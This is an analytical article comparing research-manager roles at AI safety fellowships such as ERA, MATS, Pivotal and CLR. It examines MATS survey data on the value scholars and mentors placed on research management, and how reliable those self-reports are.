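ERA runs a fellowship in Cambridge, England. In 2023 its initials stood for Existential Risk Alliance, and it still took projects on biosecurity, nuclear security and extreme climate change as well as AI. Two team members, Tilman Räuker and Gideon Futerman, described that year's research management in a post for the series *Insights of an ERA*.

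ERA accepted fellows before they had mentors. RMs hired the fellows, worked with them on their research proposals, and looked for a suitable mentor for each. The mentor then adjusted the scope of the project, discussed the subject with the fellow during the programme, and commented on the results.

If Ruth had applied to ERA, Bridget might have helped to admit her. Bridget would then have asked her to spell out the project's theory of change, the steps by which the research was supposed to make the world safer, and would have looked for a mentor only after that. Räuker and Futerman found that a written theory of change also helped later. When a project had to change direction, the fellow could reread the theory of change to see which assumption had failed.

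ERA had no research agenda of its own, and its staff spent little time on how projects fitted together. This gave RMs and fellows a lot of freedom to choose their research questions, but it gave RMs little practice at combining several projects into a larger research effort, which is a large part of a team lead's job.

Räuker and Futerman estimated how long RMs spent on each task. These are the weekly ones:

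| Task | Hours per fellow per week |
|---|---|
| Weekly meeting | 1 |
| Preparing for the meeting | 0.5 |
| Feedback on drafts, important emails and code | 0 to 0.5 |
| Discussing careers and ideas | 0 to 1 |
| Chance conversations | 0 to 1 |
| Messages on Slack | 0 to 0.5 |
| **Total** | **1.5 to 4.5** |

The bottom of the range equals the time Holmes spent on each scholar at MATS, and the top is three times that. RMs also spent two to five hours per fellow on the theory of change, mostly before the fellowship, and one or two hours on the finished work afterwards. Over eight weeks, the total is 15 to 43 hours per fellow. The real figure must be higher, because Räuker and Futerman give no hours for hiring fellows or finding mentors.

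Half of the weekly variation comes from chance conversations and Slack. These took noticeably more time than the RMs had expected, and RMs who were often in the office had many more than those working remotely. Some fellows said they wanted people to ask about their projects over coffee. The RMs assumed other fellows would find this stressful, so they asked only when it came naturally.

The scheduled meetings were more like Bridget's. RMs used them to set goals for the next week and to catch bad estimates early. One plan Räuker and Futerman mention depended on an existing implementation that wasn't in the software library.

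### What ERA's fellows thought of their managers

ERA sent its fellows an anonymous survey after the programme, and most of them answered. Räuker and Futerman report themes from the answers, without scores or the number of replies. They point out that the more critical fellows may have been less inclined to respond. They tried to correct for this by asking fellows for candid feedback in person, though that may be harder to give face to face. Both are on ERA's list of former research managers, so they were probably summarising opinions of their own work.

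Fellows generally rated research management highly. Much of the praise was for RMs who were available and took the initiative. Fellows liked having someone else look over their plans, and some benefited most from informal conversations with RMs about their field.

Fellows disagreed about how much an RM needed to know about their project. For some, that knowledge profoundly shaped the direction of the work, while others could have done without it. Most found it considerably more valuable to discuss the substance with their mentor, though most also got something out of discussing it with their RM. Räuker and Futerman think an RM's value probably depended on how involved the mentor was, how experienced the RM was in the area and how much support the fellow needed. This fits the suggestion that an RM's research experience matters more when the mentor is seldom there. ERA's RMs had another reason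 to know the field, since it's hard to find the right mentor for a project without understanding it.

Some fellows complained that the RMs were too junior. Räuker and Futerman doubted whether more senior people would have wanted the job, and linked the complaint to a feeling that parts of the fellowship could have been more professional. Examples included urgent last-minute messages and the lack of a standard way to approach possible mentors.

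They add in a footnote that ERA first called the role "Cause Area Lead" ("cause area" is effective altruists' term for a problem to work on, such as biosecurity), which may have attracted different applicants than "research manager" would have. They don't say how the applicants might have differed, but someone who applies to lead an area of research presumably expects a say in what gets studied, and may be less interested in reminding people of deadlines.

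A few fellows and RMs were a poor match. One fellow thought their RM wasn't very invested in the project, apparently because the two had different worldviews. Another fellow and their RM had different levels of ambition for the project. A poor match can do more harm when the RM also helps choose the mentor. If Bridget doesn't think much of Ruth's idea, for example, she may not try very hard to interest a busy researcher in it.

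### Who finds the mentor

ERA still accepts fellows first and matches them with mentors afterwards. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the winter 2027 fellowship will take about 30 to 35 people for ten weeks. Fellows can suggest mentors, but their research manager makes the final choice. The mentor offers an hour-long call each week. The research manager provides project management, and gives feedback on the research where their expertise overlaps with the project.

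ERA seems to have acted on the complaint that its managers were junior. It now describes them as active researchers, many of whom have mentored ERA fellows or may do so in future. *Welcome to ERA* lists seven for the AI fellowship, including a former start-up founder with a doctorate in cybersecurity and someone who spent ten years in astrophysics. If the seven shared the winter cohort equally, each would have four or five fellows. When ERA advertised the job in September 2025, in *AI Research Managers*, it asked RMs to "direct, shape, and oversee" far more, up to 15 projects each. The comparison is rough, because some RMs have other jobs and may take fewer fellows.

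In the same advertisement, ERA wanted people with experience evaluating research proposals or grant applications. It also said that RMs could mentor fellows directly, and that it was willing to hire a sufficiently experienced candidate as a research director instead.

According to BlueDot Impact's *Inside Pivotal*, Räuker is now co-director of Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London. Pivotal also used to select fellows before they had mentors, but no longer does. In *My reflections on doing a research fellowship*, a fellow with a legal background describes spending the weeks before the programme working out a direction and a possible mentor with their research manager. The fellow knew only that they wanted to study the liability of AI companies.

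In 2025 Pivotal Research introduced what it calls a mentor-first model, in which people apply to one or more specific mentors. Its summer 2026 fellows met weekly with their mentor and received weekly support from a research manager on scoping, obstacles and career plans. That support is close to what Bridget provides at MATS. Pivotal has also published a *Guide to Research Management*, which one former contract manager recommends to newcomers as a description of a typical RM's job.

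The new model helps fellows because they know whom they will work with before they accept a place. It is worse for RMs who hope to lead research, because they no longer do things like help a lawyer turn an interest in liability into a project and then work out who could supervise it. That work is closer to leading research than most of what they still do.

GovAI is more like ERA in this respect. Besides helping to select fellows, its RMs collect project ideas, recruit supervisors and pair them with fellows. Fellows choose their own projects, and supervisors are primarily responsible for feedback. Each RM has 10 to 15 fellows. GovAI receives nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 places, so its RMs get a lot of practice at judging applicants' potential.

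### Managing the research and running the programme

RMs at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a non-profit in Massachusetts, manage both research and programmes. CBAI's *Research Manager, AI Safety* (2026) assigns 70% of the role to research management, working with fellows and mentors, and 30% to programme management. The programme work covers designing reading groups and workshops, arranging speakers and writing a weekly briefing on the field. RMs also review applications and interview candidates.

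The research part of the role can be quite technical. CBAI expects RMs to help fellows with debugging, data analysis and experiment design, and an RM who contributes enough may become a co-author if the mentor and the fellow agree. But CBAI is unusually clear that mentors and fellows set the direction, and it advises people who mainly want to lead their own research to consider waiting for a different job.

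CBAI's standards may have risen. In an earlier notice for one full-time and one part-time RM, Maite, its director of operations, suggested the jobs might suit people from research coordination, teaching or programme management. CBAI still accepts varied backgrounds, but now wants people who understand research first-hand and can tell a solid plan from a vague one.

The PIBBSS fellowship, which brings researchers from fields such as physics, biology and philosophy into AI safety, started with less research support and has been adding to it. In its retrospective on the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS credits a newly hired programme director with organising useful events, but reports that fellows needed more technical support for experiments. It planned "enhanced research support" for 2025. Most of the 12 fellows listed had a PhD or more experience, so even fairly senior people wanted this kind of help.

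Two years later, Principles of Intelligence, the organisation behind the fellowship, advertised for a research manager for a cohort of about 24 in Cape Town. The RM would "supervise fellows day-to-day" alongside their mentors, and would need to nurture half-formed ideas, offer strong criticism, and judge when to do each. That could be a substantial research role, because many fellows arrive without a fixed project. The RM would also coordinate accommodation, meals, travel and visas with the operations team, which may delay their help with fellows' research.

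MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Research Students) organises participants into research groups. One contract RM there worked with six groups in the winter of 2025-26, and describes a typical three-month contract at a fellowship as five groups, each with a mentor and three or four junior researchers. An RM can't give 15 to 20 junior researchers the individual attention some ERA fellows got. But the RM can watch several mentors divide up work and handle disagreements, which is part of the argument for taking a short contract to prepare for leading a group.

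Short contracts are common elsewhere too. The Cape Town post lasts about five months and serves as a trial for a permanent job. In 2024 Pivotal Research advertised contracts that ran until the following March, with an option to extend, at £42,000 a year for full-time work. *Research Manager, AI Governance*, an April 2026 listing on the Effective Altruism opportunities board, advertised a part-time, fixed-term job with a London employer, guiding 8 to 14 fellows. The listing carries a warning that its text is AI-generated. Such contracts let people try the work without committing to it, but they often end before the research does. Pivotal funds strong projects for up to six months after the fellowship, so an RM who left in March might never find out whether the question they helped choose in January was a good one.

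### Supporting researchers who have no line manager

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) studies how to prevent futures that contain suffering on an enormous scale. Its research affiliates do conceptual work without a line manager or the mentor a fellow would have. According to CLR's *Open Position* (2026), the research manager is their main source of regular support.

CLR's affiliates get a weekly meeting by default and choose what kind of help they want. The RM may comment on drafts, criticise the quality of the work if asked, help turn a vague interest into a project, or help the researcher consider whether a direction is working. CLR estimates two to three hours a week per researcher, which is around the middle of ERA's range. Supporting four affiliates and organising talks and discussion groups would take 11 to 17 hours a week. CLR pays £44 an hour and guarantees no minimum.

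At CLR, affiliates make the decisions about their research. CLR calls the RM "a thinking partner", and the RM isn't responsible for anyone's performance. CLR also promises never to ask RMs to tell managers anything they wouldn't tell the researcher. This rules out secret assessments of the researcher, but it doesn't guarantee that everything the researcher says stays private.

However, CLR's managing director considers whether the RM is "steering affiliates in a productive direction". A major part of the RM's evaluation comes from asking affiliates how useful they found the help. An RM who thinks an affiliate is wasting a year therefore has a reason to say so, but can't insist on a change and has some incentive to be tactful.

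### Which version comes closest to supervising research

The table compares the programmes, using current advertisements and web pages where possible. It leaves out MARS.

| Programme | Who chooses the project? | Contact with mentor | Does the manager help select scholars? | Researchers per manager | Manager's contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Mentor, or mentor and scholar | At least an hour a week | Mostly left to mentors | About 6 to 10 | Salaried |
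| ERA | Fellow, with help from manager and mentor | An hour a week | Yes | 4 or 5 if shared equally; up to 15 in 2025 | Part-time or full-time |
| GovAI | Fellow, with advice | Supervisor gives the main feedback | Yes | 10 to 15 | Full-time |
| Pivotal | Fellow and mentor | Weekly meeting | People now apply to mentors | Unclear; about 25 in the cohort | Fixed term in 2024-25 |
| CBAI | Mentor and fellow | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Full-time, ideally for a year or more |
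| PIBBSS | Fellow and mentor | Unclear | Not among the listed duties | Unclear; about 24 in the cohort | About five months, as a trial |
| CLR | Affiliate | No mentor | Not among the listed duties | 4 in CLR's example | Zero-hours |

Some employers outside fellowships use "research manager" to mean a research supervisor, who helps choose the question, judges the work and is responsible for the result. A listing on the Effective Altruism opportunities board describes a research manager in San Francisco who guides the technical direction of AI safety experiments, manages the researchers and holds them accountable for their projects. The job pays $170,000 to $260,000 a year, compared with the $100,000 to $145,000 CBAI offers.

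ERA's RMs come closest to research leadership in choosing the question. They help select the fellow, work on the proposal and find the mentor, and they can see the results ten weeks later. Someone who does this for several cohorts should get better at telling which ideas will work. An RM could follow five projects properly, but 15 would leave less than three hours for each in a 40-hour week, and RMs also have to organise events.

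The role at CLR may offer more practice at judging research. Bridget can leave the hard technical questions to Ruth's mentor, but a CLR affiliate has no mentor, so the research manager may be the only person who regularly gives them an opinion on their drafts. The PIBBSS role could offer nearly as much practice if the logistical work leaves enough time. At MATS, the nearest equivalent is the extension phase.

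No RM at these fellowships is answerable for the research the way Karim is. CBAI comes closest because it measures an RM's success by what fellows publish and where they go next, but it gives the RM no authority over the research direction. At ERA, RMs can influence the direction a great deal but don't have to explain a failed project to a funder or a boss.

ERA's version of the role is probably the best of these for someone who wants to learn to lead research, particularly if the RM also gets to mentor a fellow. That judgement rests mostly on job descriptions, which show what employers hope their RMs will do. ERA's own survey is also a reason for caution, because even at ERA most fellows went to their mentors for the most valuable discussions of their research.

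## What scholars and mentors said the support was worth

ERA published themes from its fellows' answers but no scores. MATS asked people to quantify the value of the help they had received. In summer 2023 it surveyed scholars about its older coaching service, Scholar Support, and the following winter it surveyed scholars and mentors about research management.

Of the 63 scholars in the winter cohort, 56 filled in the final survey, and 92% of those had met a research manager at least once. Rocket and colleagues don't say how many mentors answered, but their totals and averages imply about 15. The same calculation suggests that about 30 of the 49 scholars who had used Scholar Support answered the summer questions about it.

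### The questions and the answers

Everyone rated out of ten how likely they were to recommend the support. They also gave its grant equivalent, the sum of money they would have valued as much as the support. Suppose Ruth has had ten meetings with Bridget and would have valued a $1,000 grant equally. Her grant equivalent is $1,000. MATS told winter respondents to answer with hindsight, so they could place a high value on a meeting that had seemed pointless in week two.

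Respondents also estimated how many extra productive hours the support had given them. In the winter, they estimated what percentage more they had accomplished because of it. The questions about grants and hours came from a 2020 review by Lynette Bye, a productivity coach who founded and runs Effective Altruism Coaching.

| | Scholars on Scholar Support, summer 2023 | Scholars on research management, winter 2023-24 | Mentors on research management, winter 2023-24 |
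|---|---|---|---|
| Length of programme | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Number of answers | About 30 | 56 | About 15 |
| Likelihood of recommending it (mean) | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Net promoter score | +28 | +23 | +7 |
| Grant equivalent, median | $750 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Grant equivalent, mean | $3,705 | $1,711 | $5,900 |
| Extra work accomplished, median | Not reported | 10% | 10% |
| Extra work accomplished, mean | Not reported | 14% | 12% |
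| Extra productive hours, median | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Extra productive hours, mean | 22 | 21 | 8.9 |

The net promoter score (NPS) is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. A score of +23 among 56 scholars means that about 13 more of them answered 9 or 10 than answered 6 or less. Among 15 mentors, +7 means a difference of one person. The programme as a whole scored much higher, with +74 from scholars and +37 from mentors.

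It's hard to tell from a rating of 7 or 8 how pleased someone is. In the comments on the summer retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, a reader argued that people inflate their ratings, so a 7 or 8 is really neutral. A MATS mentor replied that they had given plenty of 7s and 8s to scholars they were excited about, and felt bad giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. They were discussing mentors' ratings of scholars, but an average of 7.9 for research management is just as ambiguous.

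Another winter question is easier to interpret, because scholars rated how much each part of MATS had contributed to the value they got from it. The median rating was a small portion for research management and for seminars and workshops, and "a significant portion" for mentorship and for the office. The scholar who wished they'd had a research manager during their PhD chose a small portion, but called the help surprisingly useful. Others rated it higher. One wrote that MATS would have been worth less to them without the guidance of their RM, who had resolved major problems in their group and helped shape their career.

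Mentors rated the time they spent dealing with their RM at 7.3 on average, on a scale where 5 meant about as valuable as whatever else they would have done with it and 10 meant at least ten times as valuable. All but one wanted to keep the same RM, and the other wanted to try someone with a different working style. All but one were satisfied with how much time their RM spent on their stream, and the other wanted more. These answers are more positive than an NPS of +7 would suggest. 40% of mentors with an RM thought the RM could have more research experience, but a mentor can think that and still want to keep the same RM.

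### Why the averages are so much higher than the medians

Scholars that winter gained an average of 21 hours, but the median was only 10. Half of the 56 scholars therefore gained at most 280 hours between them. The scholars reported 1,200 hours in total, so the other half gained at least 920, or more than three quarters. By the same reasoning, the half who valued the support most accounted for at least 70% of the money.

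One person's answer can change averages like these a lot. In summer 2023, one scholar valued Scholar Support at $40,000. MATS checked that this wasn't a typo, and the scholar explained that the coaching had helped them choose a project, find their way around the field, make career decisions and get through difficult periods. If 30 people answered, leaving this scholar out lowers the mean from $3,705 to about $2,450.

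The same effect is larger among Bye's clients. The average value they put on four coaching sessions rose from $1,522 in her 2019 evaluation to $6,857 in her 2020 evaluation, while the median rose only from $800 to $1,000. The 2020 answers ranged from $80 to $100,000, and a single answer of $100,000 among her 59 respondents would account for about $1,700 of the average.

Discarding such answers would be a mistake, though, because $40,000 may be a reasonable price if Bridget talks Ruth out of a project that would have wasted a year. The median is a better guide to what a new scholar should expect, while the mean is better for estimating the total value a programme gets from its RMs, provided the extreme answers are roughly right. Nobody can check whether they are, so the mean is much less reliable than it looks.

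### Whether research management did better than Scholar Support

The median grant equivalent rose from $750 to $1,000 when MATS switched to research management, but the winter programme was also two weeks longer. Per week, the median was $94 in the summer and $100 in the winter. The median scholar gained one productive hour a week in both programmes, while the average gain fell from 2.8 hours to 2.1.

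Only people who had chosen to see a coach answered the summer questions, while nearly the whole winter cohort answered theirs, including people who would never have booked a meeting. People who ask for help usually get more out of it, so the fact that the winter scholars reported the same median gain per week slightly favours research management.

If research management gave similar help to more people, the whole cohort should have gained more. The data don't show whether it did. The Scholar Support users who answered in the summer reported 658 extra hours, or 82 a week, compared with 120 a week under research management in the winter. But about 19 other Scholar Support users didn't answer. If they gained as much on average as those who did, the summer total would have been about 135 hours a week, and research management brought no improvement. Research management did substantially better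 if they gained nothing.

MATS also has some evidence from people other than the scholars themselves. Former scholars graded the research plans in both cohorts, and the audience graded the final talks. The average plan scored 74 out of 100 in the summer, and the median plan scored 76 in the winter. Talks scored 86 both times. These grades don't suggest a big improvement, but they allow only a rough comparison of the two kinds of support, because the cohorts and graders were different and some summer scholars had neglected their plans.

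The clearest gain was for mentors, whom MATS had kept out of Scholar Support. Together they valued research management at $88,000, almost as much as the scholars' $95,810. The surveys are therefore better evidence that research management helped mentors, as MATS had hoped, than that scholars got more help than before.

### What mentors could and would have done instead

If Ruth's mentor would have done everything Bridget did, then Bridget saved him some time but made little difference to Ruth. To find out how often this happens, MATS asked scholars how much of the support's value their mentor could have provided, given the same amount of extra time, and whether the mentor would have been willing to spend that time if asked.

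MATS needed both questions because a mentor can fall short on either one. Ruth's mentor may be excellent at planning projects but too busy to do it. Or he may offer her an extra half-hour every week but spend it talking about his own research when she needs help with a quarrel in her group. Bridget makes a real difference to Ruth in both cases.

In the winter, 7% of scholars (about four people) thought their mentor could have done better than the RM and probably or certainly would have. Rocket and colleagues count research management as a loss for these scholars, since without an RM they might have asked their mentor for help. The other 93% were not necessarily better off with an RM, because some may have thought their mentor would have done about as well.

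MATS asked scholars similar questions about Scholar Support in the summer. Half thought their mentor could have provided some of its value, 35% thought little or none, and 15% thought nearly all. Fifty-five percent thought their mentor probably or definitely wouldn't have given them more time, close to the 57% of winter mentors who said they probably wouldn't have spent the time.

The mentors' 57% is more convincing than most figures in these surveys, because it's slightly embarrassing to admit that you wouldn't have made time for your own scholar. The remaining 43% may be too high, since it's easy to say you would have made time. Even willing mentors might not have been asked, because a scholar who wants to impress her mentor may not ask for help.

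The questions leave out everyone except the mentor. If MATS had no research managers, Ruth might set her weekly goals with another scholar, who would cost nothing and work at the next desk. Scholars valued each other highly. Half of those who didn't rank mentorship as the most valuable part of MATS ranked their peers first. But another scholar would also be short of time, and probably wouldn't be the best person to tell Ruth's mentor that he answers messages too slowly. One scholar that winter specifically valued getting a perspective on the research from someone other than their mentor.

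### Whether a research manager is worth one extra scholar

In the MATS recruitment post, Daniel Filan, the senior RM, compares hiring an RM to adding a scholar to the programme. Scholars estimate on average that research management helps them get 18% more done, so if an RM has about six scholars, their gains add up to 108% of one scholar's work. Filan warns that it's plausible but not obvious that the numbers can be taken at face value.

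He doesn't name the survey behind the 18%. It is higher than both the mean and the median from winter 2023-24, so it may come from a later cohort. The winter figures make an RM worth noticeably less:

| Estimate of the gain | Gain per scholar | Gain from six scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Filan's figure | 18% | 1.08 scholars |
| Winter mean, work accomplished | 14% | 0.84 |
| Winter median, work accomplished | 10% | 0.60 |
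| Winter mean, 21 hours out of 400 | 5.25% | 0.32 |
| Winter median, 10 hours out of 400 | 2.5% | 0.15 |

The last two rows assume that scholars worked 40 hours a week for ten weeks. The mean is the right average for a total like Filan's, because six scholars' gains add up to six times their mean. The most relevant rows are therefore those showing 0.84 and 0.32. It is unclear why these differ so much, since the same scholars answered both underlying questions, which Rocket and colleagues describe as functionally similar.

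Part of the explanation is that Ruth can accomplish more without working longer. In the example of their weekly meeting, Bridget got her to drop a large experiment that she wouldn't have learned anything from. Ruth worked the same hours that week but spent them on a better experiment. She could reasonably report that she had accomplished 10% more and gained no productive hours. Bye suspects that most of her value as a coach comes from helping people prioritise, and her clients mentioned this benefit more than twice as often as working more.

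Another part of the gap arises because 400 hours is too high a total, since few people are productive for all 40 hours of a working week. Before coaching, Bye's clients reported an average of 97 productive hours a month, or about 22 a week. If scholars are similar, they have around 225 productive hours in ten weeks, and 21 extra hours are a gain of about 9%. Six scholars would then gain the equivalent of 0.56 of a scholar, which closes nearly half of the gap. Bye's clients also gave fairly consistent answers when she asked both questions. They reported an average of 25 extra hours a month, about a quarter of their starting total, and 30% more work accomplished.

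Scholars may also find percentages hard. Someone who feels Bridget helped "a bit" may write 10% because it's a round number, without working out that this is half a day every week. The question about hours was harder to answer carelessly, because people were asked to work out a weekly figure and multiply it by ten.

If the scholars' own estimates are right, a fair range for what an RM with six scholars adds is therefore about a third to four-fifths of a scholar. An individual RM could do much better. One of Jeffrey Heninger's scholars estimated, in a comment below the recruitment post, that having him as an RM improved their productivity and future outcomes by more than 100% compared with not having him. They had done several research projects before MATS, so they had some basis for the comparison. A gain that large for one scholar would be enough to make Filan's calculation hold for Heninger,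 whatever the other five gained.

But Filan's comparison with an extra scholar leaves out the mentor's time. An extra scholar would have needed about 20 hours of it over the programme. An RM increases the output of a mentor's existing scholars and, according to the mentors, saves the mentor a few hours. Among mentors who gained any productive hours, the average grant equivalent is $690 per hour gained. At that rate, the extra scholar's 20 hours would cost $13,800, more than the $12,000 stipend for the ten weeks. The $690 is probably too high, because it attributes all the value of research management to the time saved. Even at half that rate, the mentor's time would be one of the largest costs of admitting another scholar.

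### Setting the valuations against a manager's pay

Scholars' grant equivalents add up to $95,810 and mentors' to $88,000, or about $184,000 together. At the salaries MATS advertises for Berkeley in 2026, ten weeks of an RM's time costs $25,000 to $35,000, so the scholars' total would pay for about three RMs during the programme and the mentors' total for about three more. This is only an illustration, because the valuations date from early 2024, when MATS may have paid less.

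Whether an RM's support is worth more than their pay depends on how many scholars they have. The combined total, including the mentors' share, comes to about $3,300 for each of the 56 scholars. At that rate, an RM with six scholars would provide about $20,000 of value in ten weeks, which is less than their pay. They would need eight to eleven scholars to cover it. MATS advertised in 2025 for RMs to support eight to ten, so by this measure the role roughly pays for itself at the caseload MATS planned, but not at the one Filan describes.

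This may be too harsh on the RMs, who spend much of their week running MATS. Cameron Holmes's *About my Job* puts the time per scholar at an hour and a half a week, so Bridget would spend 15 hours on Ruth over the ten weeks. If her salary is in the middle of the range, those hours cost about $1,100, which is a little more than scholars' median valuation of the support and well below the mean. Whether research management looks like good value depends heavily on whether the rest of Bridget's salary should count as part of its cost. It shouldn't count if her other projects are worth what MATS pays for them.

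A salary also isn't the full cost of employing someone. On the other hand, seven scholars and some mentors didn't answer, so the true total for the cohort may be higher. These errors are small compared with the uncertainty about what a grant equivalent means. On average, Bye's clients said they would need a grant of $6,857 to be as happy as with four coaching sessions, but would pay only $774 of their own money for them. Different numbers of people answered the two questions, and many people can't spare thousands of dollars, but it's also easier to name a large sum when somebody else is paying. If MATS scholars would pay the same fraction of their grant figures, the average RM's meetings would be worth under $200 to each of them.

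More fundamentally, a scholar's valuation doesn't measure what MATS wants from RMs, which is better research and more capable researchers, both of which it hopes will make AI less dangerous. If Ruth finds a serious flaw in the way companies test their models, thousands of people may benefit, but her grant equivalent only includes what Bridget's help was worth to Ruth. She might also pay a lot for help with a career that does nothing for anyone's safety. The comparison shows that the costs and benefits aren't wildly out of proportion, but a funder can't use it to decide whether to pay for another RM.

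### Whether to believe the answers

The ratings may be too high because people were being nice. Scholars were rating someone they had met nearly every week, and they gave their answers to the organisation that employed her and decided who could stay for the extension. They may also not have felt anonymous, since MATS was able to go back to the scholar who wrote $40,000 and ask about it.

However, people who only wanted to please MATS would probably have been more generous. The median winter scholar called research management a small part of the programme's value. Some scholars and mentors reported no extra productive hours from it, and an experienced researcher said that most of their meetings weren't a great use of time. The median scholar also said they had gained no productive hours from the Community Manager, and 51% would have preferred fewer of the weekly discussions on AI strategy.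 It's easier to criticise a discussion group than a person, but scholars clearly felt able to tell MATS when something hadn't helped them.

This reply addresses flattery better than honest mistakes. To estimate how much more she accomplished because of Bridget, Ruth has to imagine the same ten weeks without her. Perhaps she would have noticed on her own, a day later, that the large experiment was pointless. Or perhaps she would have spent a month on it, and underrates Bridget's help because dropping it now seems obvious. A modest estimate can therefore be too high or too low. If the true gain was 3%, a scholar who reports 10% has overstated it more than threefold.

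Bye had already warned in *Impact Report for Effective Altruism Coaching* (2019) that her clients' estimates were probably only a rough guide to what they produced, because of biases in self-reporting and uncertainty about what they would have done without her. Her later results also varied widely with when and how she asked. Clients who filled in her usual coaching survey gave her an NPS of +36, while the coaching got +9 in an annual survey sent to her mailing list and some former clients. MATS asked about research management at the end of the programme, when people are likely to be at their most enthusiastic or their most tired.

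Bye tried one check that MATS could copy, asking clients before and after coaching how many productive hours they had worked in the past month. The average increase was 28 hours, close to the 25 that clients attributed to coaching. Only 24 people answered both times and hardly any had tracked their hours, so the match shows that clients were fairly consistent but doesn't show that their estimates were accurate. They might also have become more productive without a coach.

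In the winter, 89% of MATS scholars filled in the final survey, so the missing answers can't change the scholars' results very much. Among Bye's clients, the response rate fell from 81% of those who started in 2018 to 43% of those who started in 2020. She pointed out that if satisfied clients were more likely to respond, the results would look too good. The same could be true of the MATS summer survey on Scholar Support, which about four in ten users didn't answer.

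None of these surveys has a comparison group. A reader suggested that Bye follow up people she had no room to coach, but she accepted nearly everyone she thought she could help, so she had no similar people to compare with her clients. MATS could make a better comparison by drawing lots to decide which streams get an RM from the first week and which get one only after the research plans are due, halfway through the programme. The graders wouldn't need to know which scholars had an RM. With about twenty mentors, as in that winter, the experiment would miss a small benefit, but it ought to detect one as large as Heninger's scholar described. Some winter mentors had no RM, but comparing their scholars with the rest would be less informative because their streams may have differed in other ways.

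Later MATS surveys mostly cover what happened to participants after the programme. In 2024, MATS surveyed 72 alumni about their careers, but their cohorts began before research management existed. MATS also surveyed scholars at the end of the spring 2024 extension and again about five months later. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses a survey from the third quarter of 2025, which asked 123 alumni how they thought MATS had helped them. It warns that successful alumni were more likely to take part, and that their accounts of what caused their success are opinions.

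The winter survey covered only gains during the ten weeks, but whether those gains last matters a good deal to someone who hopes to lead research later. Ruth may benefit for the rest of her career if Bridget teaches her to ask what she would do with a result, but if she only worked faster because someone checked on her every Tuesday, the benefit may end with the meetings. Bye's annual survey suggests that some of the benefit lasts. Eight current and recent clients reported an average of 26 extra productive hours a month, and 14 people who had stopped more than a month earlier reported an average of 11. Both groups were small, and nobody checked what the 14 had produced.

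## Whether the support brings scholars sooner to leading their own projects

Suppose that in 2029, two years after her fellowship, Ruth is running a research project that she chose herself. Bridget can take some credit for how soon this happened if three premises are true:

1. Bridget's support improved Ruth's work during the programme.
2. Some of the improvement lasted after the support ended.
3. What lasted helped Ruth lead a project earlier than she otherwise would have.

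Support can benefit a scholar for years without teaching her a skill. If Bridget's comments help Ruth get a paper published, the paper will still be on Ruth's CV in 2029, even if she never learned to structure one herself. Either the paper or the skill could get Ruth the chance to lead a project, but the skill is more likely to help her lead it well.

MATS's website describes its Research team's mission as accelerating the programme's research impact, which a scholar can add to without leading a project. Kidd does talk about moving people quickly into research lead roles, but he was explaining whom MATS admits.

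### Whether scholars' work improves

The median scholar in winter 2023-24 said research management had helped them get 10% more done, but nobody has checked such estimates against a comparison group. The same cohort rated their own research taste at the start and end of the programme, which is closer to measuring leadership. On the ten-point scale, 8 meant that someone could usually find and pursue good research directions independently, which is roughly the level of a project lead, and 10 meant that they could lead a research team.

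Rocket and colleagues report that scholars' ratings of their own taste rose by an average of 1.35 points. Halfway through, mentors gave the scholars an average score of 7.2, so they thought the typical scholar was already close to being able to lead a project. But the rise in scholars' own ratings includes the effect of everything that happened to them in ten weeks, most of which had nothing to do with RMs. The mentors' scores also may not measure taste very precisely. The unsigned overview *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026) found that in four later cohorts, mentors' ratings of different skills mostly reflected a single overall impression of the scholar.

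Scholars also became more confident about asking for money, which a project lead without an employer has to do. At the start of that winter's programme, 69% felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. Of the 42 who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, a funder of AI safety work, 30 got a grant. Rocket and colleagues credit workshops on grant applications and the research plan, which MATS had redesigned around the fund's application form. RMs helped with the plans and ran a workshop and office hours on them, so they probably deserve some of the credit, though nobody knows how much.

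### The spring 2024 extension

If research management helps people learn to lead, the effect should be easiest to see in the extension phase, when mentors step back and scholars make more of the decisions. MATS published a retrospective on the extension that ran from April to July 2024. Fifty scholars applied and 36 got in. About 16 worked in London, four in Berkeley and 16 remotely.

All 36 scholars had regular research management during the extension. Scholars mostly described it as very helpful, and more helpful than in the main programme, largely because they saw less of their mentors and had to be more independent. These opinions come from a survey that 16 scholars answered at the end of the extension, and from a survey and interviews that covered 18 about five months later. Most of the 16 had worked in London, where MATS had just expanded its research management team, so remote scholars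 may have had a worse experience than the retrospective suggests.

About 75% of scholars published their research in some form, such as a conference paper, blog post or codebase. The retrospective gives two different figures for how many passed peer review. In its summary, 57% of those who published had work accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of all scholars. In the body, 57% of all scholars published a peer-reviewed paper. Either is a good result for four months' work, but scholars' own assessments were more mixed, with equal numbers falling short of their goals, meeting them and exceeding them.

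The extra time probably explains much of this output. Scholars said they had only begun to build momentum in the ten weeks of the main programme and were far from having publishable results. One of them, Sara Price, thought the extension might be the most valuable part of MATS because it gave her more time to explore independently and work with people from other streams. The extension would have given her that time even without an RM.

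The follow-up found the 18 respondents in these situations. MATS gives percentages, so the numbers of people are approximate.

| Situation after the extension | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| PhD | 22% | 4 |
| Technical safety organisation | 6% (summary) | 1 |
| Learning new skills in industry | 6% | 1 |
| Co-founded an organisation, Decode Research | One person | 1 |
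| No job or other paid position | 17% | 3 |

These add up to 16 people. The body of the retrospective instead says that about 17%, or three people, found work at "established orgs". The two versions may both be right, since the three could include a respondent who took a non-safety technical job at a frontier AI company and the one learning new skills in industry. If so, only one of the three was at a safety organisation. The retrospective also says the follow-up took place three months after the programme in one place and five months after it in others. The data date from early December, a little over four months after the extension ended.

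Six of the 18 were doing independent research, so a third of them were leading their own projects by the broadest definition. But MATS says that several of those it followed up were continuing independent research while they looked for a permanent position, and almost all the scholars who answered the first survey wanted to join an existing organisation. Suppose Ruth spends the autumn of 2028 on a small grant, working alone on a question she chose mainly because it would look good to an employer. She is leading a project, but if she would rather have been working for Karim, it would be odd to count this as a success for Bridget.

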